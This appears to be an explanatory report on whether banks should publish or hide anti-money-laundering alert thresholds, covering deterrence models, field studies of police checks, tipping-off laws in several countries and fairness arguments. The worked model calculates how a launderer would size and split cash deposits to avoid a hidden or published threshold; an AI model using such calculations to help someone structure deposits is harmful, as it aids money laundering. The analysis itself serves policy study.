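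The simulated launderer has an unusually easy task. He can see a freeze, unlike a silent alert, and he can also see the scores of the frozen accounts. A real launderer would notice a freeze but would not normally know the account's score. He might not even know whether the score, a court order or another customer's complaint had caused the freeze.

Under its assumptions, the simulation shows that a launderer who can infer a fixed threshold and split transactions cheaply enough could noticeably weaken a detector that doesn't respond. It can't show that launderers actually learn thresholds this way, because Ni and colleagues programmed that behaviour into it. The 13.7% figure also depends on invented costs and ten days of artificial transactions, and Ni and colleagues call validation on real data an important next step. A bank could start by checking its own records to see whether customers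 begin making smaller transactions after it freezes an account they have dealt with.

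## When does hiding a threshold deter more than publishing it?

Hiding a threshold tends to deter more when offenders can easily adjust what the control measures, such as the size of a deposit, and fear a serious loss if they guess wrong. Publishing can deter more when a hidden check is so unlikely that offenders would ignore it, and they can't easily move to a place where nobody is checking. These conclusions come from economic models and studies of traffic police, and no field experiment appears to have tested them on a bank's alert thresholds.

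### A launderer who has to guess

Suppose a launderer has $100,000 in cash, and each deposit costs him $50 in time and helpers' fees. He keeps every deposit at or below $10,000 to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR). The bank also has an alert threshold somewhere below that amount, and he loses a fixed sum, *L*, if any of his deposits exceeds it.

If the bank publishes a threshold of $6,000, he makes 17 deposits of about $5,882 each, which cost him $850 in total and trigger nothing. *L* affects his choice only if it is below $350, because making ten deposits of $10,000 and accepting the loss would then cost him less.

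Now suppose the bank hides the threshold, and he knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from $2,000 to $10,000. A deposit of *s* dollars exceeds it with probability (*s* − 2,000) / 8,000. He makes all his deposits the same size, because only the largest one affects his risk. His expected cost is

cost = 50 × 100,000 / *s* + *L* × (*s* − 2,000) / 8,000

Larger deposits reduce the first term, because he needs fewer of them, but increase the second. The cost is lowest at *s* = 200,000 / √*L*, if that is between $2,000 and $10,000.

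| Loss after an alert | Best deposit size | Number of deposits | Chance of an alert | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $10,000 | 10 | 100% | $900 |
| $1,000 | $6,250 | 16 | 53% | $1,331 |
| $2,500 | $4,000 | 25 | 25% | $1,875 |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | 50 | 0% | $2,500 |

For a loss of $1,000, the formula gives a deposit of about $6,300 and a 54% chance of an alert. At that size, it would take 15.8 deposits, so the table uses 16.

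When the loss is small, secrecy mainly helps the bank detect the launderer, but when the loss is large, secrecy only makes evasion more expensive. With a loss of $10,000, he pays almost three times as much as he would with a published threshold and never triggers an alert, so a bank that judged its threshold only by the number of launderers it caught would think the threshold was useless.

Hiding the threshold deters a launderer only if the extra cost to him exceeds what he gains. Suppose the loss is $10,000. If laundering the money is worth $2,000 to him, he goes ahead when the threshold is public and gives up when it is hidden. If laundering it is worth $5,000, he goes ahead in both cases.

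The bank could also make the launderer use 50 deposits by publishing a threshold of $2,000, but it would then have to review many more honest customers. If honest deposits were spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, a $2,000 threshold would flag 80% of them and a $6,000 threshold would flag 40%. The main advantage of secrecy in the model is that a cautious launderer would treat the hidden threshold as if it were $2,000, even though it averages $6,000 and so would flag only 40% of honest deposits on average.

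The advantage of hiding the threshold depends on how uncertain the depositor is about it. If he knows that it is between $5,000 and $7,000, and he would lose $1,000 if caught, his best choice is to make 20 deposits of $5,000. He pays $1,000, only $150 more than with a published threshold, and the bank never catches him.

### What the model assumes

The launderer in this example cares only about his average cost. A more cautious one would make smaller deposits. A hidden threshold also deters a launderer only if he knows it might exist. Otherwise he would deposit $10,000 at a time and be certain to trigger an alert, which helps detection but doesn't deter him beforehand.

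The limit of $10,000 per deposit matters too. Without it, a launderer who expected to lose only $1,000 would deposit everything at once, for a total cost of $1,050. The model also leaves out filters that add up deposits over several days, which could flag him even if he kept each deposit below the single-deposit threshold.

The least realistic assumption is that every alert leads to a loss. Bank staff dismiss most alerts, as the estimate of false positives suggests, and many suspicious activity reports (SARs) probably lead to no action. Suppose the authorities would seize the whole $100,000, but only from one in 100 launderers who trigger alerts. The expected loss from an alert is then $1,000, so the launderer accepts a 53% chance of an alert. If they seized it from one in ten, the expected loss would be $10,000 and he would cut his deposits to $2,000. The same hidden threshold can therefore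 produce many alerts or none, depending on how often alerts lead to seizure.

### When a hidden check is too weak

In this model, the launderer always pays at least as much when the threshold is hidden as when it is public and set at $6,000. But the model leaves out the bank's choice of where to use its limited staff, and publishing the threshold can have an advantage there.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school tests with speed checks. Teachers who know exactly what a test covers may teach only that, much as drivers who know where the police are waiting may slow down only there. Lazear argues that the best rule depends on how difficult learning is and how much monitoring costs. He concludes that schools should announce exactly what the test requires for pupils who find learning difficult, because incentives spread too thinly wouldn't get them to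 study.

For example, a road has ten stretches, the police can watch only two of them, and the fine for speeding is $100. If drivers don't know which two are watched, the expected fine on each stretch is $20, so a driver who gains $15 per stretch from speeding obeys the limit everywhere, while one who gains $30 speeds everywhere. If the police announce the two stretches, both drivers slow down there, because a certain $100 fine outweighs either gain, and speed on the other eight.

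Suppose 100 drivers speed on 800 stretches in total when checks are announced. When checks are hidden, each driver who gains $30 speeds on ten stretches and the others on none. Announcing the checks therefore leads to less speeding than hiding them only if more than 80 drivers gain $30. If 50 do, hiding the checks reduces the total from 800 to 500.

A launderer needs only one way of getting his money into a bank, whereas the drivers in the example have to use all ten stretches and a pupil has to sit the whole test. If a bank could review only two of ten types of transaction and announced which two, he could move the whole $100,000 through one of the other eight. The announcement would protect the two types but might have little effect on the total amount laundered.

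### Announced crackdowns

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) examines this problem more formally, using an example in which the police can check 50 of 100 citizens. Half of the citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. If the police choose whom to check at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked, so 50 people offend.

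Now suppose half the citizens have brown eyes, and eye colour has nothing to do with crime. The police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. No brown-eyed person offends, but the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes do, so the number of crimes falls by half without any extra police.

The police catch nobody under this policy, because only the people they don't check offend. With random checks, they would catch about 25 of the 50 offenders. About 25 crimes go undetected in either case, so publication does better only if the aim is to prevent crime rather than catch criminals.

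The announcement works because these potential offenders ignore any risk short of certainty. In Eeckhout and colleagues' general model, a person commits a crime if its benefit, *x*, exceeds *pT*, where *p* is the probability of a check and *T* is the penalty. If *F*(*pT*) is the share of people whose benefit is no more than *pT*, the crime rate is 1 − *F*(*pT*). Concentrating checks on an announced group can reduce crime when raising the risk from moderate to high deters more people than raising it from zero to moderate.

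If most people instead stop offending at the first sign of risk, announced crackdowns lead to more crime than spreading the same checks evenly. Suppose the crime rate is 50% with no checks, 10% with a 50% chance of a check, and zero with certain checks. If there are enough checks for half the population, spreading them evenly produces a crime rate of 10%, while announcing which half will be checked produces 25%.

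Announced crackdowns also let the police estimate how much crime an extra check would deter. In the eye-colour example, half of the unchecked people offend and none of the checked people do. Moving one more person out of 100 into the checked group should therefore reduce the crime rate from 25% to 24.5%. A bank can't do the same calculation for a hidden threshold unless it knows how likely its customers think they are to be checked.

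Eeckhout and colleagues stress that offenders must not be able to switch groups easily. If people could change their eye colour for $50, brown-eyed offenders would do so and the crime rate would return to 50%. A published alert threshold has this problem because a launderer can easily change the size of his deposits.

FinCEN's border order resembles an announced crackdown more closely, since it singles out businesses by type and ZIP code. A cheque casher can't easily move its shop, but its customers can travel to another ZIP code or use a bank. Whether the order deters them depends partly on how inconvenient these alternatives are.

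### Radar checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues applied their model to speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to mid-2003. The police had two mobile radar machines for three highways. They announced some checks through newspapers, radio, the internet and local shops, and kept others secret.

Even when the police announced a check, they named only a section of highway and a six-hour period, and kept the direction, exact place and actual hours secret. The machine typically ran for about three hours in one direction, so a driver on the announced section had roughly a 3/6 × 1/2 = 25% chance of passing it while it was on. Without an announcement, the estimated chance on one of the highways in 2000 was about 1%.

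The number of tickets roughly shows how drivers reacted. The limit was 120 km/h, but the police systematically ticketed only drivers going 136 km/h or more. The shares below are the number of tickets divided by the number of vehicles that passed the radar.

| Period | Ticketed at announced checks | Ticketed at unannounced checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 2001 | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| 2002 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
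| First half of 2003 | 1.8% | 1.2% |

In the first three periods, a smaller share of drivers got tickets where the police had announced a check. In 2003 the pattern reversed. These shares aren't adjusted for the road, the time of day or the traffic, so they can't measure the effect of an announcement precisely. The schedule was at least close to random, because the police set it a month or more in advance and rotated the sections fairly mechanically.

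Eeckhout and colleagues combined their estimates with values of a human life from other studies, and concluded that an additional check would save lives worth about as much as the check cost. This result supports the level of enforcement more than the choice to announce it, since the police used announcements throughout the period and the study had no fully secret programme for comparison.

Drivers in Flanders also had little reason to evade the checks. Slowing down by 20 km/h on a 40-kilometre section adds about three minutes to the trip, and for most drivers that was better than a detour on a country road with traffic lights and a lower speed limit. A launderer who obeys the law has to leave his $100,000 unlaundered, so he will go to much more trouble to evade a check.

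Checking honest people also costs banks more than it cost the Belgian police. The police had a limited budget for processing tickets, but measuring a law-abiding driver's speed cost almost nothing. Eeckhout and colleagues show that announcements are useful in more situations under this kind of limit, because the closely watched group commits few offences and so generates few tickets. Most bank alerts, however, concern honest customers, and every alert takes staff time, so persuading launderers to stay below a threshold would remove only a small part of the work.

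### Drink-driving checks in Rajasthan

The strongest field evidence for unpredictable enforcement comes from a randomised experiment on drink-driving checks in the Indian state of Rajasthan (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*). The experiment included 40 police stations in a 2010 pilot and 183 in a larger round in 2011.

Each station's chief ranked the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. The researchers assigned some stations to check only the best road, on the same day each week where possible. Others rotated their checks among the three roads on a schedule the researchers drew up. A control group had no programme. The other stations ran checks one, two or three nights a week, from 7 to 10 p.m., for up to three months.

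Rotating checks reduced night-time accidents by 29% and deaths by 30% during the campaign and the following 90 days. Fixed checks had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two types of check was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. The abstract gives lower figures for rotating checks, 17% and 25%, but the main text reports these as the results for fixed and rotating checks combined.

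The number of drunk drivers caught helps explain the difference. In the first two weeks, stations that checked once a week caught more of them on the fixed road, as expected, since the chief had ranked that road best. At stations that checked more often, this advantage had already disappeared. Over the whole campaign, the more often a station checked the same road, the fewer drunk drivers it caught per night. Rotating stations had no such decline. Duflo and colleagues conclude that drivers quickly learned where the fixed checkpoints were and took other roads.

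But the experiment doesn't isolate unpredictability, because rotating stations also covered more roads. A driver could avoid a fixed checkpoint by taking the second-best road, but rotating checkpoints were sometimes on that road too. To separate the two effects, some stations would have needed to rotate among all three roads on a published schedule.

In the final round, police checked the second-best road in 109 station areas, including some that had never had checks and some where earlier checks had been fixed on the best road. They caught 67% fewer drunk drivers in areas that had been part of the campaign than in the control areas. The fall was also significant in the areas with fixed checks, which complicates the explanation, because drivers there should have been using the second-best road to avoid the police.

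Duflo and colleagues suggest that some drivers who met a checkpoint on one road assumed the police might be on others too. If so, even a predictable check can create useful uncertainty about places nobody is checking. A bank might get a similar benefit if a customer questioned about a cash deposit also became more careful with wire transfers.

The checks also affected sober drivers. Traffic was about 28% lower at the checkpoint sites than in control areas, although probably only 2% to 3% of drivers were drunk. Some people may have been avoiding delays or fines for other offences. A sharp fall in traffic therefore doesn't measure how many guilty people the police have deterred.

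### Would an announcement have helped?

The Rajasthan police didn't announce the campaign. Duflo and colleagues considered testing an announcement but couldn't be sure that all drivers would hear it in time, so they simulated one. They first estimated what drivers believed about the checks and how those beliefs changed after a driver encountered one.

In the simulation, announcing the start of the campaign had only a moderate effect when drivers had the beliefs measured in Rajasthan. The control stations had hardly any checkpoints (surveyors saw one on seven of 925 nights), so drivers had little reason to expect a long or intense campaign. When the simulated drivers instead had accurate beliefs about how the police ran such campaigns, an announcement stopped drunk driving completely during the campaign and afterwards.

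The best way to run an unannounced campaign also depended on what drivers believed. With the measured beliefs, the police did best with 82 days of checks, 35% of them on the most popular road. With accurate beliefs, 21 days were enough, with 75% of the checks on that road, because drivers who knew what a crackdown meant needed only a clear sign that one had begun.

Complete success should be treated with caution, because it is a model's result and has not been observed on a road. The condition behind it is still plausible. An announcement deters people if they have learned from experience that the authorities do what they announce. A launderer who has made dozens of deposits without consequences may not be deterred by a notice that the bank monitors cash.

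More intense enforcement can also help offenders learn to evade it. Duflo and colleagues cite research from Chile in which it helped fish vendors learn to disguise illegal sales from inspectors. Rotating the checks wouldn't solve this problem if the vendors' disguise worked wherever inspectors turned up.

### When evasion is expensive

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which people change their data to get a better result from an algorithm. A published rule can still work if making those changes takes a lot of money or effort.

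Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, model an attacker who knows a detector's rule and alters his messages to get past it. He tries to minimise

probability of detection + *λ* × distortion

Distortion measures how far the altered pattern of messages differs from the original, and *λ* is the price he pays for it. Suppose the detector would catch a share *P* of the unaltered malicious messages. If it doesn't allow for the attacker's changes, solving his problem gives a new detection rate, *P′*:

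*P′* = *Pe*^(−1/*λ*) / (*Pe*^(−1/*λ*) + 1 − *P*)

With *P* at 80%, the detector still catches 78% when *λ* is 10, 60% when it is 1, 35% when it is 0.5, and only about 0.02% when it is 0.1. The attacker hardly hides when distortion is a heavy burden, but hides more as that burden falls, until a known rule is almost useless.

Launderers can easily change the size of a deposit. A history of supplier invoices, staff wages and tax payments is usually harder to fake, so a bank would presumably lose less by disclosing that it checks whether a café's deposits fit the rest of its business than by disclosing a deposit threshold. This depends on the offender, since a launderer who owns a busy café already has most of the right paperwork.

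Hu and colleagues also model a detector whose rule accounts for the attacker altering his messages. It performs better than one that treats the messages as unaltered, though worse than it would if nobody altered them. Banks do something similar when they flag deposits just below $10,000.

### Hiding the schedule instead of the amount

A threshold can be public even when the timing of checks against it is unpredictable. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this for companies that must report regularly to regulators, for instance about their AI systems.

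A simulated company reports a percentage 12 times, and an auditor checks four of the reports, chosen at random. The company wants to overstate the figure by five percentage points. If it knows which reports the auditor will check, it tells the truth in those four and overstates the other eight, and the auditor never catches it. If it doesn't know and overstates every report, the auditor catches it in all 30 runs of the simulation. The auditor also catches it every time if it guesses which four reports to keep accurate.

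The second result is unsurprising because there are 495 ways to choose four reports out of 12, and the company escapes only if it guesses all four correctly. But secrecy doesn't necessarily reduce the number of false reports. The company that overstates everything misleads the regulator in all 12 reports, compared with eight when it knows the schedule. Burnat and Davidson include no penalties in the simulation, so the company has no reason to stop after the auditor catches it. The simulation shows that secrecy improves detection, but it can't show whether secrecy would deter a real company.

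A secret schedule also doesn't help if the threshold is too generous. The auditor allows a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points when a report covers 1,000 cases and 9.8 points when it covers 100. A company that bases its report on 100 cases can overstate the figure by five points every time, and the auditor won't flag it even if he checks all 12 reports. A bank that reviewed deposits on secret, randomly chosen days would have the same problem if it set its threshold too high.

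### Deterrence from alerts that nobody sees

The drivers in Rajasthan could see the police barriers, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that a single encounter was enough to change a driver's beliefs about how intensively the police were checking his favourite road. A launderer who triggers a silent alert does not see it. He may change his behaviour months later, if the bank closes his account or the police arrest somebody he knows, but by then he may not be able to tell which deposit led to the closure or arrest.

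Silent alerts therefore keep the threshold secret but lose some deterrence. A refusal is visible, like a checkpoint, but it helps someone testing different amounts find the threshold. The Belgian police dealt with this problem by publicising which section of road they were monitoring and hiding the machine. A bank could similarly announce that it examines cash deposits well below $10,000 without giving the exact amount. Careful readers can already learn roughly this from the examiners' manual, although few customers are likely to read it.

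The worked model also gives a different reason why the researchers at Spar Nord might have found no smurfing just below the bank's hidden thresholds. A launderer who feared a large loss would keep his amounts at the bottom of the range where he thought the threshold could be. The distribution just below the real threshold would then look normal whether secrecy had made laundering much more expensive or launderers had never thought about thresholds.

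A bank could distinguish these possibilities by announcing the approximate range of cash deposits it monitors at randomly chosen branches and comparing deposits there with those at other branches. It would have to examine the whole distribution of deposit sizes, deposits at nearby branches, and the number of customers who left, because a launderer who moved his cash to another bank would appear in the first bank's data to have been deterred.

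## What may a bank tell a customer it suspects?

A US bank may tell a customer that it suspects fraud, which of her transactions concern it, and why it is closing her account. It may not tell her whether it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). Britain, Australia and the European Union also forbid tipping off customers, but they protect different information. These bans concern particular reports, reviews or investigations, so they do not settle whether a bank may publish a general alert threshold. Some customers also have a legal right to an explanation, but exceptions to that right cover many of the people a bank suspects.

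### The report and the facts behind it

The US federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, published online in the eCFR, forbids a bank and its staff to disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR) or "any information that would reveal the existence of a SAR". A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse, cite the regulation and notify FinCEN of the request. It may give the SAR to FinCEN, law enforcement agencies and the regulators that examine it.

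The ban doesn't cover the underlying facts, transactions and documents, as long as the bank doesn't tell anyone involved that it has reported the transaction. If the bank has reported the café owner's four deposits of $8,000, it can still send her an account statement that lists them.

FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) explains that the ban on revealing that no SAR exists also covers documents. Suppose somebody sues a bank and demands its files on companies A, B and C, and the bank has filed a SAR only on A. If the bank hands over the files on B and C, which record its decisions not to report them, but refuses to discuss A, it reveals that it filed a SAR on A.

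This rule does not make ordinary business records confidential, such as a record of a wire transfer, but it may cover documents that a bank writes while deciding whether to report someone. FinCEN wants confidentiality to cover such documents "in appropriate circumstances", even if the bank never files a SAR, and cites court decisions that protected draft reports and internal memos. An employee's notes on an alert could also be covered.

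The regulators give three reasons for the secrecy: disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file reports. The danger of alerting a suspect fades once an investigation is over, but a bank employee who reported a violent customer may still need protection years after the trial. This may explain why the US ban has no time limit and no exception for harmless disclosures.

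### The joint statement of September 2026

In June 2025 three federal bank regulators asked for ideas on reducing payment fraud, especially cheque fraud. Commenters asked what bank staff could tell a customer during a fraud investigation that might lead to a SAR or a closed account. FinCEN, the three regulators and the credit union regulator answered on 2 September 2026 in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*.

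The regulators also had a political reason to respond. They refer to an August 2025 executive order on "fair banking", which followed allegations that banks had refused or closed accounts because of customers' political or religious views. A customer who gets no explanation can't tell whether her bank acted because it suspected fraud or because of her views.

According to the regulators, a bank can typically ask a customer where her money came from, what a transaction is for, and who is sending or receiving a transfer. It can also ask for the information it needs to assess her risk. It can warn her about fraud schemes, including one she may be taking part in without knowing it. It can tell her that it has declined a transaction or decided to close her account, that it has rejected a deposit because of suspected fraud, or that a delay, restriction or closure may be related to suspicious activity.

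Some customers will be able to deduce from such a conversation that the bank has probably filed a SAR. FinCEN and the other regulators accept this. They take the view that disclosing the underlying facts doesn't reveal a SAR merely because a well-informed person could correctly infer that one was filed. FinCEN had taken the same position in 2010, giving as examples a copy of a fraudulent cheque and a cash log with a clear pattern of structured deposits.

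The statement does not change the law or set new supervisory expectations, and banks still have to consider each conversation individually. The regulators only described what banks may disclose, so the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor goes too far when it suggests that a customer with a restricted account "may now be entitled" to a more useful explanation.

According to *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)*, by the law firm Sidley, the statement neither requires banks to explain nor gives blanket protection to those that do. But Sidley warns that banks can no longer cite SAR confidentiality when an examiner, a customer or a court asks why they gave no explanation. If Sidley is right, banks may start explaining more even though the law hasn't changed.

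### Three conversations

Suppose the café owner deposits an $8,000 cheque from a customer who booked a wedding reception. The bank's software finds signs that somebody has altered the cheque, and the bank rejects it. An employee can tell her this, discuss the date, the amount and the name on the cheque, and suggest that she ask the customer to pay another way.

A customer who knows about the $5,000 threshold for suspicious activity reports (SARs) may work out that an $8,000 cheque the bank believes is fraudulent will probably lead to one. A bank employee who describes the cheque to her hasn't revealed a SAR, but if she asks "Did you report this?", he can't answer yes or no.

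Suppose the bank closes the café's account because of the four deposits of $8,000. It may tell the owner that the closure relates to suspicious activity and discuss the deposits with her. But if the bank's internal policy is to close an account after its third SAR on a customer, it can't give her that reason.

In the third conversation, a bank employee phones to ask where the cash came from, and she asks which amount triggered the review. If she means which deposits the bank is asking about, the employee may give her the dates and amounts. If she means the alert threshold, the joint statement doesn't help, since none of its examples mentions a bank's internal limits.

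Most banks would probably refuse to tell a customer the threshold that triggered an alert. But they would need a better reason than the confidentiality of suspicious activity reports (SARs), because an alert is not a SAR.

### Would publishing a threshold reveal a SAR?

How much a customer can infer from crossing a bank's alert threshold depends on how often the bank's alerts lead to SARs. Suppose 98% of alerts are false positives, which Jensen and Iosifidis's estimate suggests is possible, and the bank reports the rest. A customer who knows she crossed the threshold then has only a 2% chance of being the subject of a SAR. If the bank reported 95% of the customers it flagged, she could be almost certain that it had reported her.

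Any bank that published a policy of closing accounts after the third SAR would have a problem, because a customer who learned that her account was closed under that policy would know the bank had filed three SARs. An alert threshold of $7,000 in cash is not directly tied to a report in this way.

FinCEN's 2010 explanation also distinguishes information about a particular person's SAR from statistics, abstract information and general discussions of suspicious activity. General information may show that a bank files SARs without telling any customer that she is the subject of one. An alert threshold seems to count as general information, since it applies to thousands of customers. This is an inference, because FinCEN's example was a summary for a bank's board.

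The regulation that makes SARs confidential also publishes the $5,000 threshold for filing them. Nobody can tell from that figure whether a bank has filed a SAR, because the duty to file also depends on the bank's suspicions.

The confidentiality of suspicious activity reports doesn't require a bank to keep its alert threshold secret, nor does it give customers a right to see the threshold. A bank can still have good reasons for secrecy, such as the risk that criminals will plan around the threshold, but it would have to justify secrecy on those grounds.

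### Tipping off in other countries

Under the international standard, the Financial Action Task Force's Recommendation 21, countries should prohibit financial institutions and their staff from disclosing that they are filing a suspicious transaction report or related information with the authorities. Countries should also protect those who report in good faith from liability. National rules implementing this standard are quite different from one another.

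| Place | What a bank may not disclose | Does the ban depend on likely harm? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A SAR, or information that would reveal one | No |
| United Kingdom | That somebody has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or under consideration | Yes |
| European Union, from July 2027 | That it has assessed or is assessing a transaction for suspicion, that it has reported or will report it, or that an analysis is or may be under way | No |
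| Australia, since March 2025 | Certain information about suspicions and reports | Yes |

The British offence of tipping off comes from section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* and carries up to two years in prison. It applies only if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. It covers disclosing even a report that staff make to their employer's nominated officer, who decides whether to pass a suspicion on to the authorities, so an employee can commit the offence before any report leaves the bank.

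The requirement of likely prejudice gives bank staff less freedom than it might seem to, as the Court of Appeal's *R v William Osmond* (2026) shows. Osmond, a solicitor, had handled a client's £4 million loan towards a London house. On 7 June 2018 an investigator from the Serious Fraud Office told him that the agency suspected the money might involve laundering. Osmond phoned the client the next day and flew to Malta a week later to discuss the enquiry. A jury convicted him of tipping off and of forging a letter for the investigators, and he received a nine-month suspended sentence.

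On 28 July 2026 the Court of Appeal refused Osmond permission to appeal, in its first case on the part of section 333A that protects investigations. His lawyer argued that the disclosure had done no harm. The judges said that likely harm is enough, and that telling the target is "inherently likely" to cause it because the target may destroy evidence or try to evade justice. It didn't matter that the client already knew about a wider, well-publicised investigation, since he hadn't known that it covered his loan.

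A person who neither knows nor suspects that a disclosure is likely to harm an investigation doesn't commit the tipping-off offence. Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA "tipping off" offence* omits this condition and lists only the disclosure, the likely prejudice and the source of the information as requirements, which contradicts the judgment. The law firm adds that a company may now be liable if one of its senior managers tips somebody off, which gives banks a further reason to be cautious.

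The harm test should matter more when the customer is a victim. A British bank may be able to tell a café owner that it has reported the fraudster who took her money, if doing so is unlikely to damage the investigation. A US bank can't tell her that it has filed a SAR, even if the disclosure would be harmless.

The EU's ban covers more of what happens before a bank files a report. *Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), Article 73 of the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, bars a bank from telling a customer that it is assessing, or has assessed, her transactions for suspicion. The regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Article 73 contains no general exception for the underlying facts. It lets lawyers, accountants and similar professionals try to dissuade a client from breaking the law, but doesn't extend this to banks.

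Suppose an employee tells the café owner, "Our system flagged your deposits, and we're checking whether we should report them." In the United States, this would be risky but wouldn't necessarily reveal a SAR, because the bank may still decide not to file one. In the EU, Article 73 prohibits the bank from telling her that it is assessing her deposits. It could presumably still ask her where the cash came from, since it needs the answer to make the assessment.

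Publishing an exact alert threshold would therefore raise a harder question in the EU. If a bank published that it assessed every deposit above €7,000, a customer who deposited €8,000 would know that it had assessed hers, even though the figure wouldn't disclose an assessment of any particular customer. Article 73 doesn't mention this case.

In Australia, it used to be a crime to disclose information from which somebody could infer that a business had reported a customer's suspicious activity, according to MinterEllison's *Imminent changes to tipping off prohibitions in AML/CTF Act*. This was almost the opposite of the US position on such inferences. Since 31 March 2025, the offence has covered disclosures that "would or could reasonably be expected to prejudice an investigation", according to *Tipping off* by AUSTRAC, the agency that receives the reports. AUSTRAC gives the maximum penalty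 as two years in prison or a fine of around A$39,000.

AUSTRAC tells Australian businesses to consider how a disclosure could affect future investigations as well as current ones. A disclosure about a customer can therefore be a crime even if the business doesn't know of an investigation or the authorities haven't opened one.

The narrower ban may also make it harder for Australian businesses to refuse customers who request their own records under privacy law. Mondaq's *Compliance crossroads* warns that people could use records of customer monitoring to "gauge the parameters of any controls". The old ban on tipping off often kept these records from customers. Under the new one, a business that wants to keep a threshold secret may have to show that disclosing it could harm an investigation, or find another legal ground for refusing.

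### A British right to reasons

Britain now requires banks to explain many account closures, under HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*. The rules apply to open-ended contracts for payment services, such as those for bank accounts, made on or after 28 April 2026. The bank must give at least 90 days' notice and an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand its decision. It must also explain how to complain, including to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the customer has that right.

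Under these rules, if the café owner opened a British account on 27 April 2026, the bank would have to give her two months' notice but no reasons. If she opened it a day later, she would get 90 days' notice and an explanation. A business larger than a micro-enterprise may not get an explanation, because it can agree to a contract that excludes these protections, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025).

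The exceptions remove much of the benefit for customers the bank suspects of a crime. The bank doesn't have to send a notice or give reasons if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has used the account in connection with a serious crime. The Treasury's draft had required a reasonable belief, but the Treasury lowered the standard to suspicion after financial firms objected that belief was too difficult to meet.

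Other exceptions apply if the bank can't complete its identity checks, if immigration law or the authorities require the closure, or if the bank reasonably believes the customer's business involves an offence and uses the account for it. Where the duty to explain conflicts with another legal requirement, such as the ban on tipping off, that requirement prevails.

A customer can draw conclusions from the lack of a notice. If the bank closes the café owner's account overnight without an explanation, and she has provided all her documents and isn't affected by immigration law, she may reasonably guess that the bank suspects a crime. She can't be sure, because the authorities might have ordered the closure. US banks avoid a similar problem with SARs by always refusing to answer questions about them, but a British bank can't do the same with closures because the law requires it to give reasons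 for most of them.

The rules also don't settle whether an explanation has to include a threshold. Suppose a bank closes a café's account because its cash deposits exceed an internal limit of £20,000 a month for small firms. If the bank told the owner, "You deposit more cash than we accept on this type of account," she would probably understand the decision. But without the figure, she couldn't tell whether the bank had applied its limit correctly, or how much cash she could deposit if she opened another account there.

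### Automated decisions and trade secrets

EU data protection law gives people a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and that no human meaningfully controls. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

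The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

If a bank uses a simple threshold, telling a customer what would have changed its decision can reveal that threshold. Suppose the bank's software automatically closes accounts that receive more than €10,000 from new senders within a week. If the bank tells a customer who received €12,000 that it would have kept her account open had she received €2,000 less, she learns the limit. The same kind of explanation reveals much less when the decision depends on a score based on hundreds of facts. The bank might say that she would have passed with a longer account history,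 but this wouldn't tell the next customer how much history he needs.

According to the court, a company that objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's interests and decides how much she may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. A bank could therefore keep its threshold from the customer, but it would have to disclose the threshold to the authority or a court and justify the secrecy.

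The judgment is unlikely to entitle customers to an explanation of most money-laundering alerts. If an employee reviews an alert and makes a genuine decision, the decision isn't purely automated. EU law also allows legislation to restrict data protection rights when this is necessary and proportionate to prevent or investigate crime. From July 2027, Article 73 will forbid banks from disclosing that they have assessed a transaction for suspicion. The right to an explanation is more likely to help when a fraud system automatically blocks or closes a customer's account. A single declined card payment may be too minor to qualify, even if the customer can't tell from the decline code which limit she exceeded.

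## Which is fairer, a line people can see or one they cannot?

A hidden threshold is hard to object to unless it does more than select transactions for an employee to review, such as causing a customer to lose her account. Public thresholds can be unfair too. In the early 2010s, US tax investigators seized money in hundreds of cases because the owners had apparently kept their cash transactions under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Auditors later examined a sample of these cases and in most of them found no sign that the money came from an illegal source.

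Critics of secret thresholds argue that people should be able to know the rules applied to them, that nobody can contest a decision they can't understand, and that secrecy can hide discrimination.

### Knowing the rules

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller invented a king called Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. One of them, as *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarizes it, is not telling people the rules they are supposed to observe. Celano argues in *Publicity and the Rule of Law* that people can't follow a rule they don't know, and that, unless their ignorance is their own fault, it is unjust to blame and punish them for breaking it because they never had the chance to choose to comply.

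The political philosopher John Rawls set a higher standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he thought rules are public only if everybody knows them and knows that everybody else does. Celano illustrates the difference with a government that sends each citizen the law in a sealed envelope. If a bank did this with its alert thresholds, the café owner would know her own but not whether the bakery next door had a higher one, so she would have no basis for complaining about unequal treatment.

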